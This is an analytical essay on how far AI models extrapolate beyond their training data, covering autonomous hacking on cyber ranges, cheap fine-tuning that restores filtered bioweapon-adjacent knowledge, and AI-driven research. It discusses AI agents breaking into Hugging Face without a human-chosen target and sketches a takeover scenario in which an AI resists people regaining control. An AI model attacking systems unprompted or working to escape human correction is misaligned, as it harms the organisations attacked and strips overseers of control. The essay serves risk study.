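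In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that weren't interrupted by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve straight successes don't prove perfect reliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would achieve them about one time in 20, but the result is clearly better than 3 in 10 on an easier network.

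Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which is presumably its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing and building the range.

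The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is hard to describe as looking up a stored solution, although the models drew on subjects with a large published literature, such as cryptography and network protocols. If a model can work out the steps to a harm itself, premise 1 matters a bit less, because nobody has to know them in advance.

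A mistake in the set-up helped the models by letting them reach protected systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network had few machines and no cloud services or real users. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling".

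No person was defending the network, which is the most important limit for premise 4. The blocking software responds to an attacker, but it won't develop a new response during the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own.

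### When a failure has consequences

Attackers that fail in AISI's ranges have lost only time and computing power. In The Last Ones, even setting off alarms carried no penalty. This makes persistence look more effective than it would be against real defenders.

If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But its failures could all have the same cause. Suppose three networks in ten lack a certain protection, and the model always gets into those and never into the others. Its success rate across all networks is still 30%, but repeated attempts on the same network don't help. Mythos's failures in The Last Ones weren't of this kind, because it sometimes finished the same network. Its early failures on Cooling Tower may have been of this kind, since it got stuck before reaching the industrial equipment.

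Defenders also learn from failed attempts. Say each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, and each failure ends the campaign with chance *d*, because the defenders notice and lock the attacker out. The attacker can succeed on the first attempt, or fail, get away with it and succeed on the second, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *p*)²(1 − *d*)²*p* + … = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

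If each attempt has a 30% chance of success (*p* = 0.3), an attacker who is never caught will eventually succeed. The chance of eventual success falls to 68% if one failure in five ends the campaign, to 46% if half of failures do, and to 30% if every failure does.

The effect is much stronger inside a long attack. Suppose each of 32 steps works 80% of the time, and the model can repeat a step until it works. Without defenders, it always finishes. If defenders detect one failed try in five, the formula gives a 95.2% chance of completing each step undetected, and the model finishes all 32 only 21% of the time. If they detect half the failed tries, it finishes about 2% of the time. A model could therefore look almost perfect on an undefended range and fail nearly every time against a good security team.

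Those detection rates are invented, and there seem to be no public measurements of how often human defenders catch AI attackers. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses, but Zero Energy had no defenders responding to the attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whole attacks in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker on a defended network also needs to recover from failures, but that isn't the same as recovering after a defender has noticed the attack.

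Real cases show that attacks involving AI can succeed against organizations with defenders, but not how an AI system copes once the defenders fight back. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which no person had chosen as their target. In November, a cyberattack disrupted some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister said AI tools seemed to have enabled it. Benefit payments continued as normal, the investigation isn't finished, and people may have guided the tools throughout.

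### A world that keeps changing

Chollet argues that nobody can train a system in advance on a changing world. His argument is strongest when the system faces opponents, because they change the world on purpose. A defender who finds an intruder may disconnect a server, change every password or leave a false trail. Security teams invent some of these responses on the spot, so no training data could include them all. There are several replies to this argument, which work better for some harms than for others.

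Human attackers also face changing conditions, and they still succeed. Criminals break into bank networks without having practised on the current version. So novelty alone isn't enough to stop an attack, and we shouldn't assume that an AI attacker must have seen everything in advance. But people may succeed because they adapt well, which Chollet thinks language models can't do. The argument therefore also needs evidence that models adapt. The best available is GPT-6 Astra's fairly good results on unfamiliar games and on Zero Energy.

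Defenders have to adapt as well, and an AI attacker is new to most of them. A security team used to intruders who work office hours might be slow to deal with one that never stops and can work in many places at once. But copies of one model probably share many habits, so a team that learns to spot one copy might spot them all. An attacker could make this harder by switching between models, since the models in Echo's study mostly found different flaws in the same software.

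Comparing AI with human attackers is most useful for understanding harms that people have already caused, such as fraud, ransomware and fast-spreading programs like WannaCry. It is much less useful for understanding a worldwide catastrophe, because no human attacker has shown that anyone can adapt well enough to cause one.

Another reply is that a situation can be new as a whole but have familiar parts. The NCSC's annual report found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of real accounts and flaws in remote access. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* quotes Sam Thornton, an executive with over 20 years in cybersecurity, who is frustrated that default passwords are still a problem. Defenders' responses are often familiar too. Governments publish guides to what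 a company should do after a break-in, so a model may have read the instructions its opponents are following.

This covers the start of an attack better than the end, because the 88% figure is only about how intruders get in. Chollet told Patel that building a new solution from pieces of old ones is "dramatically harder" than fetching the right one from memory. Mythos's exploit chains show that models can now do this in software, where they can test each piece. The reply is therefore quite strong for a single large attack on computer systems, such as those of an electricity company. It's weaker for an attack that depends on what a government does next, because governments rarely face such crises and sometimes respond in ways that surprise even their own officials.

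A model can also get new information while it works. Patel cited Google research in which a Gemini model could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after researchers gave it a grammar book and a dictionary. Almost none of that language was in its training data, but it could already use a grammar book. Similarly, a model that has never seen a company's network can scan it, read the results and change its plan. The NCSC has seen criminals use software that lets AI models do this.

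A model can use fresh information to adjust a long plan, as long as that information is available and true. A model attacking a network can usually see at once whether a password works, but it may not be able to tell whether someone has noticed the attack. Defenders sometimes set up fake servers to attract intruders, and a model that trusts what it reads could spend hours stealing data from one. In weapon-making, some of the missing facts are physical, and even an accurate measurement may take a day to arrive. So fresh information helps most in attacks on computers. It also helps in long campaigns against people if the model can learn what they are planning.

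Finally, attackers can make up for a lack of insight with many cheap attempts. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can skip the well-defended ones. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, attacking 500 companies would succeed at least once 99% of the time. At $168 each, the cost of a Zero Energy run, this would come to $84,000, though real attacks could cost much more or less. The NCSC says that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited weaknesses that weren't new, and that the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper but didn't give attackers abilities they couldn't already have had. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to keep making attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

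This is a strong reply for fraud and opportunistic hacking, where the attacker needs only some successes. It is much weaker when every part of a plan has to work. Ten independent attacks that each succeed 60% of the time will almost certainly produce at least one success, but all ten will succeed only 0.6% of the time. A plan to black out a whole continent might need closer to all ten, and after the first few attacks the other targets would be on alert. Being able to try many times also helps little when the attacker gets only one chance to cause the harm.

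The consequences of a failed attempt also depend on who controls the model. The leading companies monitor their customers, so an attacker who fails might lose access to the model. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and nobody can withdraw those once people have copied them.

### No catastrophe to learn from

Training data includes accounts of wars, coups, epidemics and the WannaCry cyberattack, but no example of anyone deliberately causing a global catastrophe, because nobody has done so. Premise 2 (dense coverage) is therefore false for the plan as a whole. The coverage argument has to rely on premise 1 to break the plan into covered parts and on premise 4 to put them back together.

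The lack of examples isn't much evidence that such a catastrophe is impossible, since nobody would be around to describe one that killed everyone. But it makes the plan harder to learn. Novels and online forums contain many stories about AI taking over the world, and a model can't learn from them which ideas would work. Researchers filled a similar gap for persuasion by measuring thousands of conversations, but nobody can do that for global catastrophes.

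When NASA first landed people on the moon in 1969, it had already broken the mission down into parts and rehearsed nearly all of them. Apollo 10 had flown to the moon and done almost everything except land. This supports premise 1, since something entirely new can consist mostly of practised steps. But the astronauts relied heavily on those rehearsals, and on physicists who could calculate what would happen in the parts nobody had tried. Someone planning a catastrophe would have to rehearse without alarming anybody. Simulations could replace some of this practice, but they would have to predict how billions of people would react.

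The difficulty depends on how long the plan has to keep working. An attack that is over in hours gives opponents very little time to do anything unexpected. Once someone has released a pathogen, the world can limit the damage but can't undo the release, so the attacker may not need to adapt any further. Weak extrapolation protects people least against harms like these, if a system can do the preparation. That preparation may still take months, and the gaps in laboratory knowledge make a pathogen harder to prepare.

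Lasting loss of human control means AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. To stay in control, a system would have to keep beating its opponents for years, while they could keep trying new things. If people had a 5% chance of regaining control each month, the system would have less than a 5% chance of lasting five years. A system that copes badly with novelty would probably do worse over time, as its opponents learned its habits.

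That calculation assumes that people's chances of stopping the system stay the same, but they might fall. A system that controlled money, factories or weapons could make each new attempt less likely to succeed. People might also come to depend on it so heavily that they stopped trying, leaving it little opposition to adapt to. The early months would therefore matter most, because the system would have the fewest resources then and its opponents would have the most options.

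## Can coverage be removed, or extended as gaps appear?

Developers can partly control what a model is able to do by choosing its training data. They can leave out text about weapons, or write practice problems for tasks the model does badly. Leaving text out is also the closest thing to an experiment on premise 2 (dense coverage), because researchers can compare two models that differ only in their training data. They have done this for biology, but with models far smaller than the leading ones.

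### Models that never read about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text. For the others, a program removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which an AI model had drawn from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology (biology that can help people make medicines or weapons). The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a final stage with more specialized text. A milder version removed only 5.0% in the final stage, because a second program read the flagged documents and kept the nearly half that it classified as harmless.

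The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably.

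So ordinary web text covers this knowledge well enough for a small model to learn some of it, which supports premise 2 for facts that people have written down. But the unfiltered model scored only 50% on the public questions, four points better than always picking the longest answer, so there was little ability for filtering to remove.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a medium-sized model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The paper describes this as a reduction of a third, counting only the part of the score above chance. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, it went from knowing about 12% of the answers to about 8%.

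One difference between the two filters was that O'Brien and colleagues preferred to err toward removing too much, whereas Chen and colleagues chose a setting that did no significant damage elsewhere. Identifying the right documents was also hard. When Chen and colleagues added the classifier that had done best on artificial examples, the model's weapons score rose slightly.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They removed medical content as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead raised that fraction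 to about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects.

Small fragments of text probably matter because models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford point out that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English training documents, a few of which quoted French sentences. A filter that keeps documents mentioning a dangerous topic only in passing may leave enough for a model to learn from.

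In both Rathi and Radford's medical models and a set of protein models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. A filtered model can still become more capable while that gap widens, and an attacker would care about its capability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with and without those labelled as viral, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the filtered model's by 0.071, about 36% as much (with a range from 13% to 60%).

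### Putting the knowledge back

Companies can teach a finished model to refuse questions or to "unlearn" a subject, but attackers who download the model can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Filtering a subject out of the training data is much harder to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about the missing subject for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models still substantially resisted learning it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke one of the safeguards they had added after training but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

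305 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.06% of what the models originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing this safeguard would cost an attacker who already had suitable text less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap but think getting the text could be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and their accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to collect.

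Missing data stops being an obstacle when it is easy to get. For the protein models, fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but even a thousandfold increase would leave it below $80,000, which a government or a rich criminal group could afford.

An attacker may not need all of the missing data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect plants and animals, including people, out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on several related virus species and held one species out. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one AI chip, the model predicted the held-out species' sequences about as well as it predicted harmless sequences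 from its original training. When they held out a whole genus, the next larger group, the model improved much less. For one virus family, its error measure fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps, and for another it didn't improve significantly after 2,000.

We would expect this pattern if premise 3 (coverage gives competence on new instances) is true and extrapolation is weak. Data on close relatives was enough for the model to handle a new species, but data on more distant relatives mostly wasn't. A filter therefore has to remove a wide range of material related to what it is meant to keep out, because an attacker can use that material.

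Developers could make removed abilities harder to restore. Rathi and Radford found that undoing their strictest filter in their largest model took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to get worse at predicting it throughout pretraining. Restoring the ability in a 1-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues instead supplemented filtering by training models on deliberately false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that text that resembled biology helped the models guess.

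None of this stops someone from giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Another safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous material, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

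The test required little more than reading, though, because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. It doesn't show that a model with no knowledge of virology could use a stack of papers to plan months of laboratory work, or notice that one of the papers is wrong. A model with web access might do better than a person who has only the papers, but if the material is online, the person can read it too. Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous material is rare in the training data and hard to find elsewhere.

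### Working out what is missing

Even if every document that states a fact is removed, a model may still learn the fact if it can infer it from hints elsewhere. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place identified only as City 50337. Afterwards the model could often identify the place as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning. In another task, they trained the model on numerical inputs and outputs of a hidden function. It could then write the function as a line of code, at least for simple functions such as 3*x* + 2.

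The ability was unreliable. The model failed to learn some functions, and it did badly when each example came from one of two functions and nothing showed which. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so Treutlein and colleagues expected the ability to improve as models got larger. But in 2024 they thought that probably no model could yet use it to work out something dangerous.

It isn't clear how much we can learn about filtering from the Paris result, because GPT-3.5 had been trained on an enormous amount of text about Paris before the experiment. A commenter on the researchers' post suggested that the fine-tuning simply connected a new name to a concept the model had already learned. Filtering tries to keep the model from learning the concept in the first place. A model trained on no text about Paris might still use the distances to place City 50337 on a map, but it couldn't answer questions about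 what people eat there.

Another commenter worried that a model could use each pattern it infers to infer the next, so that its knowledge might end up far from anything in its data. That is possible, but the simple explanation is incomplete either way, because the models were much better at predicting distances and function values than at stating the patterns behind them.

The filtering experiments came later and test the worry more directly. O'Brien and colleagues' models kept most of their ordinary biology knowledge but scored at chance on the removed material when they had to judge each answer separately, so they hadn't inferred the missing facts from the rest. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models did fill in part of what was missing. The results probably differ because nobody can deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, whereas a viral protein follows the same physical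 rules as any other protein. If so, models will be better at inferring missing knowledge that follows from general rules than facts that could have been otherwise. A much larger model might infer more of both, but nobody has published such an experiment on a leading model.

Filtering works best on a model that needs many examples and can't fill gaps for itself. If sceptics are right that current models generalize poorly, filtering should protect fairly well against harms that depend on rare knowledge, provided that someone actually does it. A model that generalizes better could learn from the few documents that the filter missed.

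OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for a model it released for download, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in the same article that companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a filter removed or how well it worked.

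### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked poorly in earlier studies of rude and hateful language. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small number of documents, such as the genes of a particular virus, but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Tendencies depend less on particular documents, since a person can be rude without ever having read an insult.

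Hacking is closer to a general tendency in this respect, because ordinary programming teaches so much of it. Anthropic says Mythos picked up its hacking skill that way. If a developer removed every article that mentions exploits, all the examples of programmers repairing flaws would remain. Removing those as well would ruin the model's programming ability, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Persuasion is probably even harder to remove, since nearly every opinion column, advertisement and school essay teaches some of it.

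Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a newer method meant to avoid the choice between a safe model and a useful one. GRAM adds several groups of extra neurons to every layer of a network and assigns each group a subject. Training on virology text, for example, updates only the virology group. After training, the developer can delete that group or keep it for trusted users. One training run with four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language) gave 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed the knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did.

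Cybersecurity was on that list, but the result doesn't show that developers can remove hacking ability, because the researchers measured only how well the model predicted the next token of text on each subject. A model that predicts security articles badly may still find a flaw in a program, because the general part of the network has learned from ordinary code. Anthropic accepts that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

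Developers can therefore deliberately make premise 2 false for some harms, and weapon-making is the best candidate. Filtering training data would probably be most effective at keeping a model below the threshold for helping novices with known weapons, because novices are least able to supply what the model lacks. It would help much less against experts and very little against hackers.

### Practice on demand

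Companies put far more effort into adding coverage than into removing it. For reinforcement learning, they build environments, each with a task, a simulated place to do it and a way of scoring the result. To teach a model to book flights, for example, a company could copy an airline's website, ask the model to book the cheapest ticket to Oslo next Friday, and write a program that checks the booking. The training data comes from the model's own successful attempts, so the company can cover a task that was missing from the web without anyone writing down how to do it.

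Companies can also have a strong model write training text for a weaker one. Olmo 3 made large gains on the MuSR murder mysteries after training on only 125 questions, for which Spiesberger and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write worked answers. The gap on logic puzzles was harder to fill, as even 500 exact copies raised accuracy on unseen puzzles by only 6.5 percentage points.

Gaps in a model's hacking skills shouldn't last long once a company wants to fill them, because software can check exploits quickly. Training a model to persuade requires real people, though researchers have already collected conversations on a large scale. Gaps in laboratory skills are the hardest to fill. A simulated cell culture is useful practice only if it goes wrong in the same ways as a real one, and building such a simulation would require much of the unwritten knowledge that the training data lacks.

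### One skill at a time, or general ability?

Patel has argued since late 2025 that this rehearsal is a bad sign for AI. People don't have to practise with every piece of software before starting a job, he reasons, so companies wouldn't need to teach models spreadsheets and web browsers in advance if the models were about to learn as people do. Sutskever makes much the same complaint when he compares models to a student who has practised every competition problem. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that researchers still have no good methods for making what a system learns in one situation carry over to another.

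Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Patel a different explanation in February 2026. He argued that companies build environments for the same reason they collected web pages for pretraining. They want enough variety for the model to learn something general, and aren't trying to teach it every skill or document. Goddard and colleagues' small networks learned a general method once their tasks were varied enough, so this is at least possible.

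These views predict different things. If companies are covering skills one by one, a model should need about as much practice in the thousandth environment as in the tenth. If they are building general ability, it should need less practice in each new environment than in the ones before, even when the new one has little in common with them. Companies presumably have records that would show which view is right, but they don't publish them. In a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra points out that outsiders can't easily test for transfer, because they don't know which tasks the model trained on.

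The public evidence on transfer is mixed. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, practice on murder mysteries didn't help with detective puzzles, but practice on Python exercises did seem to help with different Python problems. The jump in hacking ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos would be the most impressive example of transfer if Anthropic's account is right. But *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, suggests that the improvement came mainly from explicit reinforcement learning, not from a research breakthrough or a bigger pretraining run. The post offers this as a suspicion, and Anthropic is better placed to know, though it also has reasons to prefer the more impressive explanation.

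If a model has to learn each skill separately, a company could keep it harmless by choosing what it practises. The company could decline to build environments for breaking into networks or evading shutdown. It might build them anyway, since businesses pay for software that tests their defences, but the choice would matter. If practice gives general ability, a model could become good at those things after training only on harmless tasks. Cotra worries that companies are heading straight for a system that learns new tasks from very few examples, and that they could get there almost entirely through simulations and their own internal use. The public would then encounter its abilities all at once, without having got used to weaker versions.

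### Could a weak generalizer build a better one?

Someone could share Chollet's doubts about how well existing AI systems extrapolate and still worry that those systems will help build a successor without this weakness. Much of AI research is programming, running experiments and reading papers, which the web covers about as densely as anything. Many of the experiments also produce a score that shows whether an idea worked. So a system that generalizes poorly might still do AI research well, and that research could produce a better way to learn.

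An AI that generalizes poorly might still find a better way to learn, even though that takes an unfamiliar idea and Voigt and colleagues' small models were worst at unfamiliar structures. Evolution produced human brains, which generalize well, by trial and selection, without understanding anything. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and a company has to pay for every large experiment, so the analogy shows that this is possible, not that it is likely to happen soon.

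Companies already report that AI does a lot of their research. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people were still supervising the work. A system can also lead work without having had the idea for it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos, quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, describes several early claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed them up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. Some were "reliable execution of a human-specified approach", as broad coverage would lead us to expect.

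An outside test found a similar split between engineering and judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please about their own questions, but the result fits the idea that engineering is well covered and judgement isn't.

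Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. Suppose AI contributes one unit of progress, this makes AI better and leads to *r* further units, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain, and with *r* = 0.9, it multiplies that gain by ten. The loop becomes self-sustaining only when *r* reaches 1, and then it continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. A loop can therefore speed up research a great deal without being self-sustaining. The value of *r* may also change as models improve.

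AI seems more likely, at least at first, to extend coverage than to invent a better learner. Writing a simulated website and a program to grade the results is ordinary software work, and models are already good at it. A company whose models can build their own practice environments could fill gaps in hacking or planning much faster than one that has to hire people to build them. Gaps in laboratory work would shrink more slowly, because somebody would still have to do the experiments and record how they went.
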